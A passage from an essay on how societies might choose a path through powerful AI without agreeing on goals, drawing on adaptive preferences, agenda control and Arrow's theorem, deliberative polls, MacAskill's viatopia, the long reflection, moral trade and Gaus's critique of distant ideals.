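One participant in that thread thinks that instead of looking for the best future, society should become better at moving from its present state to a better one, even if it never reaches the ideal. Moorhouse replied that the two approaches mostly recommend the same things, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. That is probably true at present, but their recommendations could diverge. The philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that the nearest improvement may sometimes move a society away from the ideal. Pursuing the ideal would then mean giving up a fairly certain gain for something the society might have misidentified.

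These questions may affect how fast AI should develop. A reader of the LessWrong summary objected that they make little practical difference now, because anyone who worries about them should first make AI safe and keep it out of bad hands. But another participant in the April thread argued for a pause now, because AI may improve faster at coding and science than at philosophy, leaving people with enormous power and no better idea of how to use it. The reply was that a pause in about two years would achieve more, since AI could by then help with the philosophy. Who is right depends on how good AI becomes at moral reasoning, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

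The Cosmos Institute, which supports people building AI for human flourishing, thinks no theorist can work out the best future in advance. Its *Optimization and its Discontents* draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought people discover good ways to live through "experiments in living". It criticizes MacAskill's later theory, set out in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026).

MacAskill developed that theory because many accounts of value imply that the best future would consist of endless copies of one life. Raising every life in a world of varied, excellent lives to the level of the best one would improve that world, because somebody would gain and nobody would lose. If only the level of each person's wellbeing matters, the improved world is as good as one in which everybody lives an identical copy of the best life. The world of copies must therefore be better than the original varied world.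 MacAskill finds this hard to accept, and proposes that each additional life adds less value when many similar lives already exist.

The Cosmos Institute agrees that variety matters, but for a different reason. It argues that free people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways, so a formula that ranks futures beforehand has to assume what they would find. This is a good reason not to build a society around anybody's formula. A civilisation that had committed itself to the theory that looked best a few years ago might now be filling space with copies. But the institute also says that some futures are much better than others, so it doesn't reject ranking altogether. MacAskill doesn't claim to have a blueprint either. He told 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

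### When a path changes the values that judge it

The path a society takes can change people's values, which have so far served as a fixed standard for comparing paths. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that future people might engineer themselves or their children to be content with a life far worse than they could have had. Those people would sincerely say that their ancestors had chosen well.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called this kind of contentment an adaptive preference. The title comes from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should count as a success if the wants had shrunk to fit what was available. One of his test cases was the British industrial revolution, when new ways of living changed what people wanted as well as what they had.

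The economist Amartya Sen cited a 1944 survey of the health of widows and widowers near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although the widows were probably no healthier. Many of the widows had apparently learned to expect so little that they didn't think of their condition as bad. People who lost their jobs and political influence to AI might adapt similarly, and their loss wouldn't show up in a satisfaction survey.

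Not every changed preference is like this. Someone who moves to a city and comes to love it may have learned something. Elster's test was roughly whether people would keep the preference if they were free to choose the alternative. If they would, the preference may be genuine.

### Choosing for people with different values

L. A. Paul discusses the same problem for individuals in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Suppose you could become a vampire, and all your friends who have done it say it is wonderful. You can't know beforehand what it is like, and their enthusiasm may only show that vampires enjoy being vampires. Having a child is a more ordinary example. Paul suggests that a person can reasonably choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like. That is less helpful for a society, because a majority curious about transformative AI would be choosing for a minority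 that isn't.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to both present and future values. Imagine that a society must choose between a path where machines do nearly all the work and one where people keep most of their jobs. The scores below are invented.

| Path | By today's values | By the values people would have on that path |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do nearly all the work | 40 | 90 |
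| People keep most of their jobs | 70 | 80 |

If today's values have weight *w* and later values have the rest, the machine path is better when

40*w* + 90(1 − *w*) > 70*w* + 80(1 − *w*),

which means when *w* is below a quarter. Writing the choice this way makes the disagreement clear, but someone still has to choose the weight. Pettigrew thinks that it can depend on how much the later person has in common with the present one. The method also assumes that a score of 90 means the same to both sets of people, which is doubtful if one of them has learned to expect less.

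### How technologies change morals

The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and his colleagues use the term "technomoral change" for the way technology and morality alter each other. They object to judging a future technology only by present morals, because the technology may help change them. John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra have described several ways technology changes morals. It can give people new choices, alter what they expect of one another, or change how they see something.

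In vitro fertilisation did all three. The journalist Robin Marantz Henig reports that in a 1969 Harris poll most Americans thought such methods were against God's will. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in England in July 1978. In a Gallup poll the following month, about 60% of Americans favoured making the treatment available to couples who couldn't otherwise have children. Doctors gained a new duty to help, and many people came to see infertility as a medical problem instead of a fate. Some couples also came to feel they had to explain why they had no children.

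The two polls asked different questions, so they can't show exactly how much opinion changed. They also can't separate the possible causes. Many critics had feared that the babies would be deformed, and Louise Brown was healthy, so some people changed their minds because they had learned a fact that gave them a reason to approve. Others may simply have got used to the idea, which isn't a reason to approve of it.

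### Can later approval justify a path?

People who suspect that some of their values are mistaken have a reason to choose a path that lets those values improve, rather than judge every path by present values and ignore whether future people would approve. A society that used only its present values in 1800 would have judged the future partly by the values of slave owners, and the American majority of 1969 might have prevented in vitro fertilisation.

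Relying only on later values is worse, because any path that reliably produces people who approve of it passes the test, whatever else it does to them. Both paths in the example above pass. The extreme case is a society of digital minds trained to love serving their owners. They would all approve, but their approval would be almost no evidence that the path was good.

A stricter rule would require approval both before and after. It would rule out the digital servants if people today object to creating them, and it would partly protect against a company that changes what people value and then satisfies the new values. But it would also have blocked many reforms that people opposed at the time, so it strongly favours whatever already exists.

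It seems better to treat later approval as evidence, and to ask how likely people would have been to approve if the path had been bad. Suppose that we start out thinking a path is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 95% of good paths would win later approval. If 90% of bad paths would win it too, approval raises the chance that the path was good only from 50% to

95 / (95 + 90) ≈ 51%.

If only 30% of bad paths would win approval, the chance rises to 76%. These numbers are invented too, but they show why it matters so much how people came to approve. Approval is better evidence when people know what they gave up, can criticise the path safely and could still live differently. It is also better evidence if they still approve after learning how somebody set out to change their minds.

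Realists can accept this reasoning as it stands, because they think there is a moral fact that the approval could be evidence of. A relativist would say the path is right relative to the later values and perhaps wrong relative to ours. But most people have views about how their values should change. They would be glad to have their minds changed by a good argument, and horrified to have them changed by someone using a drug. For a constructivist like Street, those views are part of a person's present values, so people today can welcome some changes in what their descendants care about and reject others without claiming to know the moral truth. Someone who didn't mind the drug would judge differently, and Street would have no neutral standard for correcting them.

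All of this works only if later generations can still change course. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape now but which may soon set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls contentious the claims that society is unusually easy to shape at present, that people can shape its future values, and that those values will later become rigid. If those doubts are justified, later generations can correct many of our mistakes. But if MacAskill is right, the first generation with powerful AI could determine what everyone after it approves of, and their approval would not be evidence that it had chosen well.

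## How to choose a path without agreeing on the goal

The first people to have powerful AI will have to choose a path while they still disagree about what matters. They could vote, but if there are three or more options, the result can depend on the order in which the options come up.

### A vote that goes in circles

Suppose three groups of equal size rank three options for AI.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
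|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | Accelerate | Pace | Stop |
| Cautious people | Pace | Stop | Accelerate |
| Opponents of concentrated power | Stop | Accelerate | Pace |

The third ranking makes sense, though it looks odd. Someone might want nobody to build superintelligence, but prefer a free-for-all to slow development under licence because they fear licensing would leave superintelligence to a few companies.

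Suppose two-thirds of people prefer accelerating to pacing, two-thirds prefer pacing to stopping, and two-thirds prefer stopping to accelerating. Whichever option society chooses, two-thirds of people would prefer one of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

Suppose a legislature votes between two of the options and then puts the winner against the third. If the first vote is between pacing and stopping, pacing wins and then loses to accelerating. If the first vote is between accelerating and pacing, accelerating wins and then loses to stopping. The option introduced last always wins, so whoever sets the order can decide the result without changing anyone's preferences.

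Legislatures, international negotiators and company boards often decide by a series of two-way votes, as *No Way Out* (2025) points out. Charles Plott and Michael Levine tested the agenda's influence in their own flying club, which had to choose a fleet of aircraft. They helped plan the order of the votes, and the club chose the fleet they wanted. Their follow-up paper, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), concludes that controlling the agenda is sometimes enough to control the decision. But committee members who can talk freely may notice what the chair is doing, and the clearest evidence comes from experiments that severely restricted conversation, according to *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978).

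Voters can also look ahead. If accelerating comes last, cautious voters can see that pacing would lose to it, so they vote for stopping in the first round even though they prefer pacing. Stopping then beats accelerating in the second round. A chair who expects this can still get acceleration by putting pacing last.

A chair who can choose each proposal after seeing the previous result may be even more powerful. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) assumes that all the voters look ahead and that the chair can't make binding promises. Suppose a ban is in force and the chair is an optimist who can hold two votes. The chair proposes pacing, then acceleration, and both pass. Even the group that most wants the ban votes to replace it with pacing. This group prefers acceleration to pacing, and if the ban survived the first vote, the chair would propose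 pacing in the second and win.

Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, such a chair gets their favourite policy from any starting point, provided that for every other policy there is some alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds when a decision involves three or more separate issues, and AI policy covers speed, ownership, military use and who gets the profits. The result also depends on a deadline, because the chair has much less power if people can reopen the question indefinitely. A legislature can usually amend an AI law the following year, but a vote to launch a superintelligent system might be final.

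McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when several issues are at stake, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other. But such a chain may be hard to arrange. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller show that moving the outcome towards the centre of opinion is much easier than moving it away. A clever chair who sets the agenda is therefore more likely to be able to choose among moderate AI policies than to get an extreme one.

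### No voting rule avoids every problem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method could turn people's rankings of three or more options into a satisfactory collective ranking. He set five conditions:

- The method works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a ranking and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
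- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting between pairs of options fails the second, and methods that award points for each position in a ranking fail the last.

Suppose 60 people rank accelerating first, pacing second and stopping third, while 40 rank pacing first, stopping second and accelerating third. A first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one. Pacing wins with 140 points, against 120 for accelerating and 40 for stopping. If stopping weren't on the ballot, accelerating would beat pacing by 60 votes to 40. The points method also rewards dishonesty. If the 60 pretended to like pacing least, pacing would fall to 80 points and accelerating would win.

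The political scientist William Riker concluded that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) also discusses critics who think some of the conditions are too strong. Gerry Mackie, for instance, argues that how people rank a third option can be relevant to a choice between the other two. In the example, all 40 people in the minority ranked accelerating last and nobody ranked pacing last, which seems a fair reason to choose pacing.

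Another way to avoid the problem Arrow identified is to let people grade each option instead of only ranking them. Arrow used only rankings because he doubted that anyone could meaningfully compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. His theorem means that "what the public wants" can depend partly on the voting method, though it doesn't make democratic decisions about AI arbitrary.

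### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

The cycle disappears if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite point on a shared scale and likes options less the further they are from it. On a scale of speed, pacing lies between accelerating and stopping. The optimists and the cautious have single-peaked preferences on this scale, but the third group doesn't, because it prefers both ends to the middle.

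If the third group ranked pacing second, pacing would beat each of the other options by two to one, whatever the order of the votes. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative. This works even if people disagree about the best speed, as long as they agree that speed is the issue.

Deliberation seems to help with that. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, examined nine weekend deliberative polls covering 13 issues, including electricity in Texas and whether Australia should become a republic. For each issue, they found the scale that fitted the most people's rankings and measured how many it fitted, before and after the discussion.

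The share rose by ten percentage points on average. The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their property taxes. Half the participants there discussed taxes first, and half discussed the local airport first. Most of the rise on taxes came while each half was discussing taxes, so it's unlikely that something outside the discussions caused it. Agreement on a favourite option increased on only four of the 13 issues, so participants didn't generally move towards the same answer.

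AI may be a harder case. The share rose by 14 points on little-discussed issues but didn't rise on the three most prominent ones. On those three, it rose by eight points among participants who knew most about the subject at the end and fell by 11 among those who knew least. AI was a minor issue for most American voters in the spring of 2026, but it may not stay minor. This is a reason to hold deliberations early, before the public has heard the arguments many times.

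A shared scale can also hide what some people care about. If the organisers of a citizens' assembly present AI policy as a choice of speed, people who care mainly about who will control AI may look confused when they are answering a different question. Cycles may also be too rare in practice to justify this risk. List and colleagues cite several researchers who think they are rare, though the question isn't settled. Pollsters could check for a cycle on AI by asking people to rank all the options, instead of asking about a pause one month and a race with China the next.

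### Is keeping options open neutral?

People who can't agree on a goal might still agree not to rule any out. This seems especially sensible for AI, because a government can end a pause in AI development, but people may be unable to regain control of a superintelligence that has escaped.

But waiting harms some people far more than others. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to succeed, in which case everyone gains 100 points, or fail, in which case everyone loses 50. Launching it immediately is then worth 25 points on average. If a year of research would reveal which result to expect, society could wait and launch only after good news. For a healthy person who loses 10 points by getting the benefits a year later, waiting is worth half of 90, or 45. For a dying patient who loses 90 points, it is worth half of 10, or 5. The healthy person is therefore better off waiting and the patient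 is better off with an immediate launch, even if they agree on all the facts.

Some people also want to close certain options permanently. Constitutions ban slavery partly so that no later majority can bring it back, and someone who worries about the enslavement of digital minds might want an equally permanent ban. People therefore disagree about the value of keeping options open, though probably less than they do about most values. Many supporters of acceleration would accept a delay of a few months if they believed researchers would learn something important from it. They would have less reason to accept an indefinite delay, which for many people alive today would close the option they care about most.

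### Viatopia

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), by William MacAskill, goes further than keeping options open. MacAskill uses the word for a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares this to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where to go but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

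MacAskill adapts an idea from Rawls to describe what such a state would contain. Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are things that would help a society whatever future its members are aiming for. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, the ability to gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. He also wants people to reflect on their values and better arguments to win public debates over time.

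MacAskill contrasts this with two older approaches. Utopians decide what a perfect society would be and aim for it, and later generations have usually found their plans appalling. The philosopher Karl Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", solving the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks that approach won't be enough when superintelligence arrives, because many huge problems will come at once. Someone will have to decide, for instance, whether to hurry towards cures or slow down and invest in wisdom and security.

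Viatopia may not settle that question either. Its list includes both abundance and low risk, so an accelerationist can stress abundance and a supporter of a ban can stress low risk. To choose between acceleration and a ban, people would have to decide how much abundance and low risk are each worth, which is what they already disagreed about. A follower of Popper could also argue that no problem is more urgent than preventing extinction, and that working on it requires no theory of the best future.

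The goods on the list aren't equally useful to everyone. Thomas Nagel made this complaint about Rawls's list in 1973, and it applies here too, since a community that wants a simple rural life has little use for advanced technology. Keeping many futures possible also conflicts somewhat with making viatopia's institutions hard to overturn, because stable institutions rule out the futures in which people abandon them.

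Still, the idea is useful for spotting bad paths. A path that leaves a single company in control of everything, or makes war likely, does badly on almost every item, so people with very different goals can agree to reject it.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that most people are unwilling or unable to discuss where society should go, so expecting a consensus on viatopia is itself utopian. The deliberative polls suggest that this is too pessimistic about small groups that have a weekend for discussion, but it may be right about whole countries. Another reader suggested that society should never settle on a final goal and should keep improving its ability to choose. That would protect people from committing to a mistake, but they would never reach the best future if it needs a lasting commitment.

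### Who would govern a long reflection?

One version of viatopia is the "long reflection", which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take its time working out what a flourishing society would be before doing anything irreversible. Most people wouldn't have to spend their days on philosophy. Ord has compared the long reflection to the Renaissance, which shaped its age although most Europeans took no part in it.

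One impatient country could end a long reflection for everybody by building superintelligence. Someone would have to prevent that, and an institution strong enough to do so everywhere might also be strong enough to decide what people conclude. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that a long reflection would require something like a world government, which might never give up its power to prevent change.

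Dividing the power would help, but someone still has to decide when the reflection ends. If every country must agree to end it, a single holdout can keep superintelligence banned forever, but if any country can end it alone, the reflection lasts only until the first one wants to stop. An intermediate rule, such as a two-thirds majority, avoids both extremes but still makes the ban easier to continue than to lift. Supporters of acceleration might therefore refuse to join unless the ban expired automatically on a fixed date.

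Even a well-run reflection might not lead to agreement, since people who reason carefully from different values may end up disagreeing more. It would still be somewhat useful if they learned facts in the meantime, such as whether anyone can make superintelligence safe. But that is a reason to pause for a research programme rather than for centuries of philosophy. A shorter pause would also need less enforcement and lead to fewer deaths.

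### Trading with people who want something else

People who never agree on a goal can still make deals. In an example from Forethought's essay on convergence and compromise, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about reducing litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. Economists and philosophers call this moral trade.

A similar deal might be possible on AI. Suppose accelerationists put 80% of their weight on fast medical AI and 20% on the freedom to build superintelligence. Their opponents put 90% on stopping superintelligence and 10% on slowing down medical AI. If a coin toss decided each issue, each side could expect to get half of what it wants. If they trade, the accelerationists get fast medical AI, which is 80% of what they want, and their opponents get a ban on superintelligence, which is 90% of what they want.

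The deal fails if the cures depend on superintelligence, because then one side can't give the other what it wants. More generally, trade works best when people care about different things. In Forethought's example, two people who value worship but believe in different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. If both sides of the AI debate cared only about superintelligence, they could compromise, but they couldn't both get most of what they want.

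Trust is a further problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would remove many obstacles to trade. But a bargain about whether to build superintelligence has to be made before then, when each side can still cheat. Another problem is that future generations, chickens and digital minds have nothing to trade, so they will benefit from a bargain only if one of the parties cares about them.

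Threats could turn moral trade into extortion. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he pays her. Whatever Bob does, the result is worse by his standards than if Alice had never existed. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose much of what they have even if nobody carries out a threat. When people carry out threats, the damage can be enormous on moral views that count suffering for more than happiness.

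It can be hard to tell a threat from an offer. If a country would otherwise build superintelligence, its offer not to in return for aid is a trade. If it starts a programme only so that others will pay to end it, it is making a threat. Other governments would have to guess which it was doing, and paying a country that was making a threat would encourage more threats. Laws against blackmail work fairly well within countries, but Forethought's essay leaves open whether groups with very different values would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last.

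Voting can also get in the way of trade. A majority could ban something that it mildly dislikes but a minority values highly, even though both groups might have done better by bargaining. The opposite danger is that a few people gain all the power and have no reason to bargain with anyone.

### The same rules for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls described a more stable kind of agreement called an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles for their own reasons. A Christian might support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, while an atheist might support it because people should think for themselves.

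Rawls distinguished this from a truce that lasts only as long as neither side can win. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe often tolerated each other for that reason, and whichever side grew stronger was tempted to stop. The difference matters for AI because it could shift the balance of power very quickly. A company or country that agreed to limits only because it feared its rivals would have no reason to keep to them once it was far ahead.

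Americans may already have the beginnings of an overlapping consensus on AI. In September 2026, 86% wanted independent safety standards, and that group could include a parent, a trade unionist and someone who fears extinction, each with a different reason. But people who agree on a general principle can still disagree about the details. Some of the 86% would want the standards to block a model only if it could help make weapons, while others would want them to block one that could replace a million workers.

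Rawls also meant the idea only for people willing to offer one another fair terms, and mainly for basic matters such as rights and how a country makes its laws. He didn't expect it to settle every policy. A consensus on who may make decisions about AI and on the right to challenge them therefore seems more achievable than one on the best speed of development.

D'Agostino (2018), in *How Can We do Political Philosophy?*, doubts that people need even this much. Rawls thought people could cooperate only if their shared idea of justice rested on a deep moral consensus, and D'Agostino disagrees. Drivers with nothing else in common keep to the same side of the road because each wants to avoid a crash. An agreement on AI could work the same way if every country wanted to avoid an accident more than it wanted to win. It would be much less secure if each hoped to get ahead while the others kept to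 the rules.

### Gaus's warning about distant ideals

Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), questioned whether a society should aim at a distant ideal. Holbo (2016), in *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, explains the argument by comparison with a climber who wants to get as high as possible. The climber should probably climb the mountain they are on rather than look for the highest one, which they probably can't see from there.

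The argument depends on how institutions affect one another. A reform that works well alongside one set of institutions may do harm alongside another. Improvements would always bring society closer to the ideal only if each institution could be improved separately. For this reason, Gaus (2018), in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, thinks societies are almost certain to face "The Choice" between making nearby improvements and pursuing an ideal that lies elsewhere.

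Suppose a society scores 50 and could reach 60 with modest safety rules for AI companies. Its reformers believe that public ownership of AI, with everyone sharing the proceeds, would score 90. During the transition, the score would fall to 30, because the government would have taken over the companies before it knew how to run them. If the society might get stuck at 30, it should try for public ownership only if the chance of success is above 50%, because even odds of 90 and 30 average 60, the same score it could reach with the safety rules. The chance would actually need to be higher, because this calculation ignores the bad years of the transition and the possibility that public ownership would score below 90.

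The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) explains that people who all think alike see only a few of the possible arrangements. A more diverse society can see more of them, but its members also disagree about what they are looking for.

The usual reply is that a society that only makes immediate improvements may get stuck where no small change helps, even though a better society is possible. A review from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, gives this as the reason to have an ideal, though it reports that Gaus still thinks making the immediate improvement is usually the better rule. Others reply that societies often don't have to choose between immediate improvements and the ideal. People who fix one injustice may learn from it what a fully just society would be like, and some reforms both improve things now and move society closer to the ideal.

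MacAskill's viatopia partly avoids Gaus's objection, because people aiming for it don't need to know which kind of society would be best. But they could still face a similar choice. Faster development might bring a cure next year, while the slower path to viatopia offers only a better chance of choosing well later.

Gaus's advice works best when a society that has climbed the wrong hill can come back down. Powerful AI might remove that option by letting whoever is in charge make their institutions permanent. Whether people could still leave the nearest hill would then matter more than its height. In the example, a society might do better with a score of 55 that it can keep improving than with a score of 60 that it can never change.
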